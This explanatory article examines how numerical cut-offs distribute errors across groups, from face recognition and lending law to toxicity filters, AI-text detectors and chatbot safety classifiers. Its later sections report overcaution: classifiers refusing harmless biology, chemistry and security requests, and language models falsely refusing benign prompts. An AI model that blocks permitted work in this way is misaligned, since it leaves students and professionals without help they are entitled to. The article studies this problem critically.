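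Risk estimates may reflect earlier wrongs. Hellman has argued that people have a reason to avoid compounding an injustice, even one someone else committed. If a group's members default more often because past lenders shut them out of good loans, a lender who relies on their default rates adds to the harm, even if the rates are accurate. Supporters of a common threshold can accept this and still doubt that changing the threshold is the right way to repair the harm. Lower lending standards can leave risky borrowers with debts they cannot pay, and when a court releases higher-risk defendants, the victims of any new crimes may be neighbours from the same disadvantaged group.

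### Protecting the worst-off group

Both positions compare groups with each other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that equality alone is a poor goal, because an operator can reach it by making the system worse for everyone else. They recommend minimum performance levels that the system must meet for every group. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for the worst-off group could then be acceptable even if another group's rate was ten times lower, while a rate of 1 in 20 would be unacceptable even if all groups shared it.

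An operator can meet such a standard by raising the common threshold. This avoids treating anyone differently by race, but it has a drawback. Suppose, for example, that the operator will accept no more than 1% false positives in either group A or group B.

| | False positives in A | False positives in B | Misses in A | Misses in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold of 2.83 | 0.23% | 1% | 43% | 25% |
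| Thresholds of 2.33 for A and 2.83 for B | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

Members of B get the same result under a common threshold as under separate ones. The common threshold spares some innocent members of A but misses far more of A's positives. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a miss, which may leave a violent offender free in a police search and leaves a patient untreated in a chest X-ray.

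The worst-off group can change with the kind of error. In the British laboratory test, Black women had the most false positives at loose thresholds, and Black men had the most misses at the strictest threshold. An operator that protects whichever group has the most false positives has therefore judged false positives to be the worse error.

Some campaigners, including Guariglia, would rather stop police using face recognition than adjust its threshold. The civil-liberties group Liberty takes a middle position in its response to the British government's consultation on face recognition. It wants legislation to list the purposes for which police may use the most intrusive forms, with independent authorisation.

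Police reply that the technology catches dangerous people. Arrest counts are relevant to that claim, but they do not show how many of those people officers would have found by other means, or what error rate among innocent people is worth accepting to find them.

### Three points of disagreement

The case for a common threshold depends on scores meaning the same thing in every group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that this was not true of a score American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the algorithm predicted costs and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Correcting the gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from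 17.7% to 46.5%.

Similarity scores can also mean different things in different groups. If 5% of cases in each of groups A and B are positives, a score of 2.41 means a 45% chance of being positive in A and a 15% chance in B. A common threshold treats these unequal risks as equal. Applied consistently, the principle of Corbett-Davies and Goel would favour separate thresholds or, preferably, a correction that made each score mean the same risk in both groups. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that, with historically biased data, different thresholds can bring predictions back into line with true probabilities. When scores are calibrated and trustworthy, however, separate thresholds reduce accuracy for at least one group.

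Which errors matter most depends on whether the decision punishes or helps. When a flag leads to jail or a police stop, the main victims of error are the people wrongly flagged, and their advocates compare false positive rates. When a flag brings extra care, the victims are the people the system missed. A court can use the same risk estimate either to detain defendants or to offer them help with housing, and a gap in false positive rates matters much less when the court is offering help.

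Lending is harder to classify, since a loan can help a borrower or ruin them. Wu and colleagues judge that withholding credit from people who deserve it does more social harm than lending to people who cannot repay. The lender in the credit-score experiment made the opposite judgement because it counted only its own losses.

**Whether the operator may use group membership.** Many people object to separate thresholds on principle, because they let a person's race change the decision. Wu and colleagues call this the criticism of "latent affirmative action", and note that it applies to almost any rule that equalises results between groups. Supporters reply that ignoring race or sex can itself produce errors, as with risk scores that are too high for women. Wu and colleagues give an example from Dwork, Hardt and others in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and the less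 talented into finance, while the majority does the opposite. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from finance will choose the minority's weaker candidates.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a university that wants to admit more Black students should use the most accurate prediction available, including race if that helps, and then set different thresholds by race. Excluding race from the predictor can make both accuracy and equity worse. The argument is persuasive as economics, but separate thresholds are the step that United States law most clearly restricts.

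### What the law allows

No law in the table below sets a general limit on the gap between groups' false positive rates.

| | Separate thresholds | Testing by group |
|---|---|---|
| US, employment tests | Forbidden by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin | No federal statute requires it, though guidelines expect records of selection rates |
| US, lending | Forbidden by race and sex | Not generally required, and often difficult |
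| US, police and courts | Almost certainly unconstitutional by race; sometimes allowed by sex | No general federal requirement |
| EU | No rule on thresholds, but discrimination law forbids many uses | Required for high-risk systems under the AI Act |
| UK | No rule on thresholds, but a race-based one is probably unlawful | Public bodies must take reasonable steps to check for bias |

### The United States

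In the 1980s, many American public employment offices gave job seekers a general aptitude test and converted each score to a percentile within the person's own racial group, which worked like a separate threshold for each group. *Issues in Equity and Law*, published by National Academies Press, describes how the Labor and Justice departments reached opposite conclusions about whether this was legal and fair. In 1989, a National Academies committee defended adjusting the scores because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its mistakes fell more heavily on minority applicants who could have done the work.

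In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress made it unlawful for an employer to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, U.S. Code, 2011). The ban has no exception for employers trying to equalise errors between groups. A court could still have to decide whether a software-generated CV score counts as a test. Employers have had more latitude with physical standards. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require different numbers of push-ups from men and women if the standards were equally demanding.

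*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing test results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it legally liable. The Court also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. A developer who compares error rates by group before launch therefore faces less legal risk than an employer who moves a threshold after seeing applicants' results.

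The city feared liability for disparate impact, a doctrine that can make a neutral practice unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended that. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991. A claimant must show that a practice causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the claimant can respond with an alternative that would serve the employer equally well.

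The doctrine concerns adverse impact and has never been a direct check on false positive rates. Under federal guidelines from 1978, published in the eCFR, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer justifies it. The usual warning sign is a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. If a flag meant a job offer, groups F and G above would fail this test, with selection rates of 40% and 28%, although their error rates were identical. Hedden's two rooms would pass, at 60% and 50%, although their false positive rates differed.

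The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability since an executive order of April 2025. The most detailed statement of its reasoning is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination, and an employer would need to show only that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid purpose.

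Under the opinion, a claimant must identify an equally effective alternative, and one whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable is not enough. Moving a threshold nearly always gives up something, such as a few correct matches, so on this reading a claimant could seldom win by proposing a different one. Better scores would be a stronger alternative. The opinion also treats a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. That could cast doubt on an employer's decision to move a common threshold to narrow a racial gap, though a change meant to cut errors for every applicant would be easier to defend.

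Other agencies moved in the same direction:

- The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules, which cover recipients of federal funds, in December 2025, according to the Office of Legal Counsel.
- The housing department proposed deleting its test for such claims in January 2026, which would leave the question to the courts, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.
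- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its main credit-discrimination rule from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.
- The Transportation Department dropped part of its rules in June, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports.
- The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

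The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July it also voted to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966, as Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Those reports count employees by race and sex, which has helped the agency decide where to look for discrimination, but they have never measured whom a screening tool wrongly rejected.

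These changes leave the statutes in place. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Disparate-impact liability also survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, which the NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, welcomed. A national employer therefore still has a legal reason to measure results by group. New York City also requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit compares selection or scoring rates, not errors.

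Federal law forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, so a bank could not lawfully use the racial thresholds in the credit-score experiment. Testing for racial disparities is also difficult, because federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race except for mortgages. Lenders who want to test other loans often estimate race from surnames and addresses.

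The Constitution binds police and courts directly. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* for the rule that any government decision in which race played a role must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding legal test. A police threshold that depended on race would probably fail it. Courts have been more tolerant of distinctions based on sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS could take sex into account because doing so made its predictions more accurate.

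### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk. Providers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. They must also document the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, which in practice requires testing by group.

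European privacy law makes such tests difficult because it restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health and other sensitive characteristics. Article 10(5) of the Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the data to others and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

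This permission covers testing. It would not support separate racial thresholds, because applying them would require each person's ethnicity for every decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI. It also proposed postponing the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Neither the 2024 text nor the proposed one has a rule on thresholds or on how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

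Older discrimination law partly covers separate thresholds. EU directives forbid less favourable treatment by race in jobs, goods and services, with narrow exceptions for measures that compensate for disadvantage. Accurate statistics do not excuse different treatment. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. A lender that set separate thresholds for women and men because they defaulted at different rates would face the same objection. A threshold that corrected for faulty software would be easier to defend, since it would be meant to treat people the same, but the directives do not settle whether it would be lawful.

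The Act also adopts part of the third moral position. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a short list of purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or people suspected of specified serious crimes. Liberty wants Britain to adopt a model inspired by this one.

### The United Kingdom

British law on testing comes mainly from a case about police cameras in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned, sued South Wales Police, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. The court found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, that the data protection assessment was flawed, and that the force had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

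The force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty, which they could not delegate. Having an officer check every alert was not enough either. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the force had breached its duty by failing to investigate whether it was.

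*Bridges* therefore requires a police force to make reasonable inquiries but does not set a maximum gap between groups or prescribe a threshold. A force could meet the duty, find a gap and keep its threshold, provided it had properly considered the consequences. It might still face a claim of indirect discrimination, and would then have to show that the threshold was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

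Separate thresholds would run into the stricter rule on direct discrimination. Suppose a camera flagged white passers-by at 0.60 and Black passers-by at 0.66. The police would stop a white man who scored 0.62 but not a Black man with the same score. British courts do not generally accept good motives as a defence to direct race discrimination. The police could argue that the two scores were not equally strong evidence, so the men's situations were not comparable. No British statute settles that argument.

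On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for new legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. Police would have to follow a new legal code of practice, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Businesses, including shops, would have a separate code, which matters because the equality duty binds only public bodies and those carrying out public functions.

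Rigorous testing would turn the general inquiry that *Bridges* requires into a specific obligation. However, the announcement does not mention thresholds, and it describes the replacement algorithm for searches of recorded images as "without bias". The Home Office's summary of the laboratory test made that claim only for certain settings, and a force could run the software at a lower threshold. To prevent this, the code would have to tie approval to the threshold that the laboratory tested and require a new test before any force lowered it.

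William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November, but said in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that they leave open who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new powers, before Parliament.

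## Text filters and detectors that use a numerical cut-off

Setting separate thresholds by race requires knowing each person's race, but a text filter usually has only the text. Its false positives can still fall mainly on one group. That group may be people who write in a particular way, such as speakers of a dialect or people using a second language. It may also be the people a text is about. If a filter has learned to link the word "gay" with abuse, it will remove harmless posts about gay people, whoever wrote them.

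### Toxicity filters and African American English

A toxicity filter estimates how likely readers are to find a post abusive or offensive. Developers train it on posts labelled by people. Sap and colleagues (2019) tested whether this training disadvantages African American English, a variety of English common among African Americans. They trained a classifier on each of two sets of labelled tweets, estimated the dialect of each tweet and compared false positive rates between dialects. On one set, the classifier labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Tweets by people who identified themselves as African American were also more likely to be labelled offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research.

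Tweets rarely come with a record of the author's race, so researchers infer the dialect from the words. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four varieties: African American, white-aligned, Hispanic or other. The paper therefore compares ways of writing, and only indirectly compares Black and white users.

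The bias starts with the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. The annotators' own race did not affect how they rated the dialect. Some may have mistaken ordinary features of the dialect, or slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, for obscenity.

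Bad labels also distort the test, because a tester counts a flag as correct whenever the annotators agreed with it. Suppose 100 tweets in the dialect are harmless, but annotators marked 30 of them offensive. If the classifier flags 27 of those 30 and 32 of the other 70, the tester reports a false positive rate of 46% (32 of 70), but the true rate is 59% (59 of 100). The 46% figure from 2019 is therefore probably too low.

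The problem extends beyond one team's annotators. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and the classifiers generally predicted abuse in African American English at substantially higher rates than in Standard American English. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove the bias from the score itself by training a classifier to detect toxic sentences while penalising it for relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives for the dialect and barely affected how well the classifier found hate speech.

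*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined software that labels the emotion in a text and still found a gap. In the model with the largest gap, the false positive rate was 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. The best-performing models wrongly detected more anger and disgust in the dialect, and less joy. A moderator who treated anger as a sign of abuse would carry this gap into moderation decisions, though the study examined only emotion labels.

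*How AI Fails* (2025) lets users move the cut-off of a toxicity model with a slider. It argues that a moderation team may think of 0.5 as a neutral setting, but that at any setting the model silences one group more than another for saying the same thing. A shift in scores between the groups has this effect at every cut-off except the extremes, where the model flags everybody or nobody.

Filters can also make later filters worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that when developers screen training text for language models, they remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. A model trained on so few examples of a dialect is more likely to misjudge it.

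### People who are written about

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2018 study that showed how identity words become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments. The word "gay" appears in 200 of them, and 120 of those are abusive. Of the other 9,800 comments, 490 are abusive. A model that could use only the presence of this word would give every comment containing it a score of 0.6 and every other comment 0.05.

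With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags all 80 harmless comments that contain the word and none of the other 9,310. The overall false positive rate is 0.85%, which would meet an operator's limit of 1%. The scores are even calibrated on this set. A real filter also uses the rest of the sentence, so the gap is smaller, but it still flags harmless comments more often when they contain the word.

The 2018 study proposed measuring this bias with synthetic sentences. A tester can put different identity words into the same harmless sentence and compare the scores, and any difference must come from the identity word.

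A single cut-off can wrongly flag people who write about themselves in a distinctive way. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a popular toxicity-scoring service, which rated many of them more toxic than white nationalists. Any single cut-off low enough to flag those white nationalists would also have flagged these drag queens.

False negatives also affect the people a text is about. If annotators overlook anti-Black abuse, a filter trained on their labels will give such abuse lower scores and let more of it through.

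### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, and teachers use them to look for cheating. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, as Liang recounts in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Of the 91 TOEFL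 essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that the detectors penalised a limited vocabulary. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native. The detectors then flagged far fewer of them, even though an AI had edited them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them.

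The two sets of essays also differed in topic, purpose and the writers' age, so the 61% cannot all be attributed to writing in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers with a version corrected by a professional editor. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the data. The table gives the false positive rates of eight of the 13 detectors they tested on documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as written without AI.

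| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing changed the wording but not the author, yet a writer who paid for it would have been less likely to be wrongly flagged by MAGE and more likely to be wrongly flagged by Fast-DetectGPT. The direction of these changes is more certain than their size, because the paper gives two different figures for some of them, such as a fall of either 9.1 or 13.0 points for MAGE.

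The study has no native writers for comparison, so it cannot measure any gap between groups. False positive rates near 100% mainly show that a detector's standard cut-off is useless for academic prose. But Binoculars flagged almost none of the same manuscripts, so non-native academic writing does not inevitably cause false positives.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very low false positive rates for the label "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers relaxed its confidence cut-off and also counted essays that it labelled "mixed". This check breaks the results down by year and cut-off but not by language background, so the rate could still be higher for second-language writers than for applicants overall.

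### Why short texts fare worse

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, has reported that non-native writers had significantly more false positives only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin is describing its own product, but the arithmetic makes its claim plausible. If a detector averages evidence over the words of a text, and each word contributes independently, the spread of scores shrinks with the square root of the length, so 900-word texts have a third of the spread of 100-word texts.

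Suppose native writers' scores average 0 and non-native writers' scores average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 at 100 words and one third at 900 words. A detector that flags scores above 2 would flag 2.3% of the native writers' short texts and 6.7% of the non-native writers'. At 900 words, both rates would be below 0.001%. If the threshold were 1, the detector would still flag 6.7% of the non-native writers' long texts, compared with 0.13% of the native writers'. Turnitin's finding therefore may not hold for a detector with a lower threshold.

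*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that one pooled threshold gave very different false positive rates for Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. The study did not test non-native writing, but it concludes that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and test. Its method gives no verdict when the evidence is weak, and it recommends against basing decisions about people on a short-text detector alone. Autistic writers may also need their own test, though the earlier evidence cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* is anecdotal.

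### How laboratories set their blocking classifiers

The companies behind the leading chatbots use guard models to stop people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The guard model scores each exchange, and the company blocks those that score above a cut-off.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its version in the most detail. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of rules separating allowed from forbidden content, and use it to produce training examples for the classifier. Once the system is running, a detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

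The developers judge the downside of such a system by how much ordinary traffic it refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and its successor 0.05%. Anthropic measured the earlier rate on the combined traffic of its free and Pro users. These rates include correct refusals, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so the overall false positive rate cannot be much higher than the refusal rate.

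A cut-off also reflects how much a company wants to avoid missing dangerous requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that its classifier blocks anyway. Widening the margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, than for earlier models.

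Anthropic reported at launch that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05%. When the safeguards pass a request to a weaker Claude model, as happens in Anthropic's own apps, they harm the user less than an outright refusal would.

### What 0.1% can mean for a small profession

Suppose people send a chatbot a million harmless requests a day, and its guard model blocks 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Toxicologists send 1,000 of these requests, and the guard model blocks 400 of theirs because questions about lethal doses look dangerous. The false positive rate is 40% for toxicologists and 0.06% for everyone else.

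The developer then retrains the classifier on the complaints it receives, most of which come from the general public, and halves the overall rate.

| | Harmless requests | Blocked at first | Blocked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 600 (0.06%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 500 (0.05%) |

The toxicologists have gained nothing, and their share of the false positives has risen from 40% to 80%. The 40% chance of a block on each request also understates the disruption to their work. If blocks are independent, only about 0.6% of their ten-request conversations would finish without a block, compared with 99.4% of other people's.

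An overall rate of 0.1% would even have allowed the classifier to block every one of the toxicologists' requests.

### Which subjects and professions Fable 5 blocked

Anthropic set up Fable 5 to hand over most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from outside testers. The model handed over about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, and Vals AI reported that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

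Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with the weaker model answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. The second method lowered the overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

An anonymous tester gave 120 harmless exam questions on eight subjects to Fable 5 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. An older Claude model answered every question.

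| Subject | Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Each subject had only 15 questions, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely if the true block rate were below about 80%. The absence of blocks in computer security conflicts with Vals AI's result. The exam questions test factual knowledge, while Vals AI's may have required practical work, which is closer to what the classifier targets.

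Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, reported complaints from security professionals that the model rejected anything loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Anthropic classes everyday defensive work, such as log analysis and reverse engineering of malware, as benign, and counts any blocks of it as false positives. It also blocks a large share of what it calls low-risk dual use, such as looking for weaknesses that other tools can already find.

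Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. The change should be noticeable to people who ask about lab results or study biology, but not to virologists, toxicologists and drug developers, because the company still blocks professional research in these fields.

Anthropic does not count those blocks as false positives, because it defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's scope, and dual-use research is within that scope. Researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine prevents, so their requests can look like those of someone making a weapon. The classifier works as designed when it blocks these requests, even though the researchers are harmless. To measure how much the safeguards hinder a profession, one therefore needs the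 share of its legitimate requests that the company blocks, including blocks the company considers correct.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar improvement for cybersecurity, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Allowing a kind of request reduces blocks even if the classifier's scores are no more accurate.

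### Cut-offs by language and category

None of these rates is broken down by the user's language or dialect. Research on guard models covers misses in different languages better than it covers false positives. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, on prompts asking for misinformation. ShieldGemma flagged 6% of them in English, 5% in Turkish and Farsi, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. Because it missed at least 94% in every language, the differences between languages matter less than the overall failure. A tester would have to repeat this with harmless prompts to measure false positives.

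An operator could choose a cut-off for each language, since software can identify a language far more reliably than a person's race. This would correct for scores that run too high or too low in a language, but it would not help where the scores carry little information, as may be the case for Igbo. *AfriGuard* (2026) takes the more demanding approach of training a guard model on prompts in ten African languages and their English translations. These pairs are also useful for testing, because the request is the same in both versions and cannot explain a difference in their scores.

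Setting a separate cut-off is harder for dialect, because a platform that used a higher toxicity cut-off for African American English would have to infer the dialect of each post, and short posts contain little evidence of it. Better labels and the training method of Xia and colleagues avoid the need to infer the dialect of each post.

AI labs already use separate safeguard classifiers for different subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. This is sensible because the harm from a miss differs by subject, but it concentrates false positives on people who work in the subjects with the strictest thresholds.

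### Looser filters for vetted users

The laboratories have introduced separate thresholds for users whose role in these professions is verified. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) already provided for some users to bypass the blocking classifiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access with reduced blocking for security teams, while the company's generally available models still block most cyber work. A parallel programme covers the life sciences. Anthropic applies the same principle to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.

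OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also runs a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer classifier-based refusals for work such as analysing malware, while continuing to block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Some of OpenAI's partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate security questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in April 2026 the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and lists tiers called Blue and Red.

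Thresholds that depend on a person's verified role are easier to defend than thresholds that depend on race, because a verified role is evidence about the risk. Suppose a company considers it 1,000 times worse to help an attacker than to block a harmless request. To minimize expected losses, it should block a request when the chance of misuse exceeds about 0.1%. If one in 100 unverified people who ask for a working exploit would misuse it, the company should block them. If only one in 10,000 verified security testers would, it should answer them. The company applies the same threshold for the probability of misuse to both groups, which leads to a different threshold for the text in each group.

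The argument fails for harmless people who cannot get verified. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations, with plans to expand. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some life scientists, but it limits special access to selected institutions with which it has service agreements. An independent researcher abroad may pose no more risk than a colleague at an approved company and still face the stricter filter. Only a better classifier would help a school pupil asking about giraffes.

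The programmes could, however, supply the missing breakdown by profession. A laboratory knows who its verified users are, so it could run its standard classifier on their requests without blocking any, and count how many the classifier would have blocked in each profession.

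## Refusals by language models

A guard model blocks a request when the request's score passes a cut-off, but the language model behind it can also refuse. Developers teach it when to refuse by training it on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and by rewarding the replies that raters prefer. The company that runs the model can change its behaviour further with written instructions. Neither the training nor the instructions normally produce a visible score, so there is no cut-off to adjust.

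### How far the threshold analogy holds

Pushing a model towards refusal usually works like lowering a filter's threshold, because the model declines more harmful requests and more harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Adding more of a pattern linked to refusal increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

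*OPIUM* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Steering cut the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. With a refined method, the model complied with 27.5% of harmful requests and fully answered 61.3% of harmless ones, both slightly better than without steering. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, so this gain resembles the effect of a more informative score.

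Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, or reduce one with little change in the other. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on a mix of refusals and harmless answers in many languages. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but its false refusals rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. They then trained it on preferences between pairs of its own replies, which lowered false refusals to 5.3% and left harmful compliance at 2.0%. The final model was much safer than the original and had almost the same false refusal rate, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 84% to 68.5%.

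The analogy fails in other respects. A fixed threshold gives the same decision on the same case every time, but a language model may answer a question once and decline it the next time. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that, inside the model, harmless requests that it wrongly declines are mixed in with the requests it answers, so a single cut-off would not separate them. If refusal depended on one score, the wrongly declined requests would lie close to the harmful ones.

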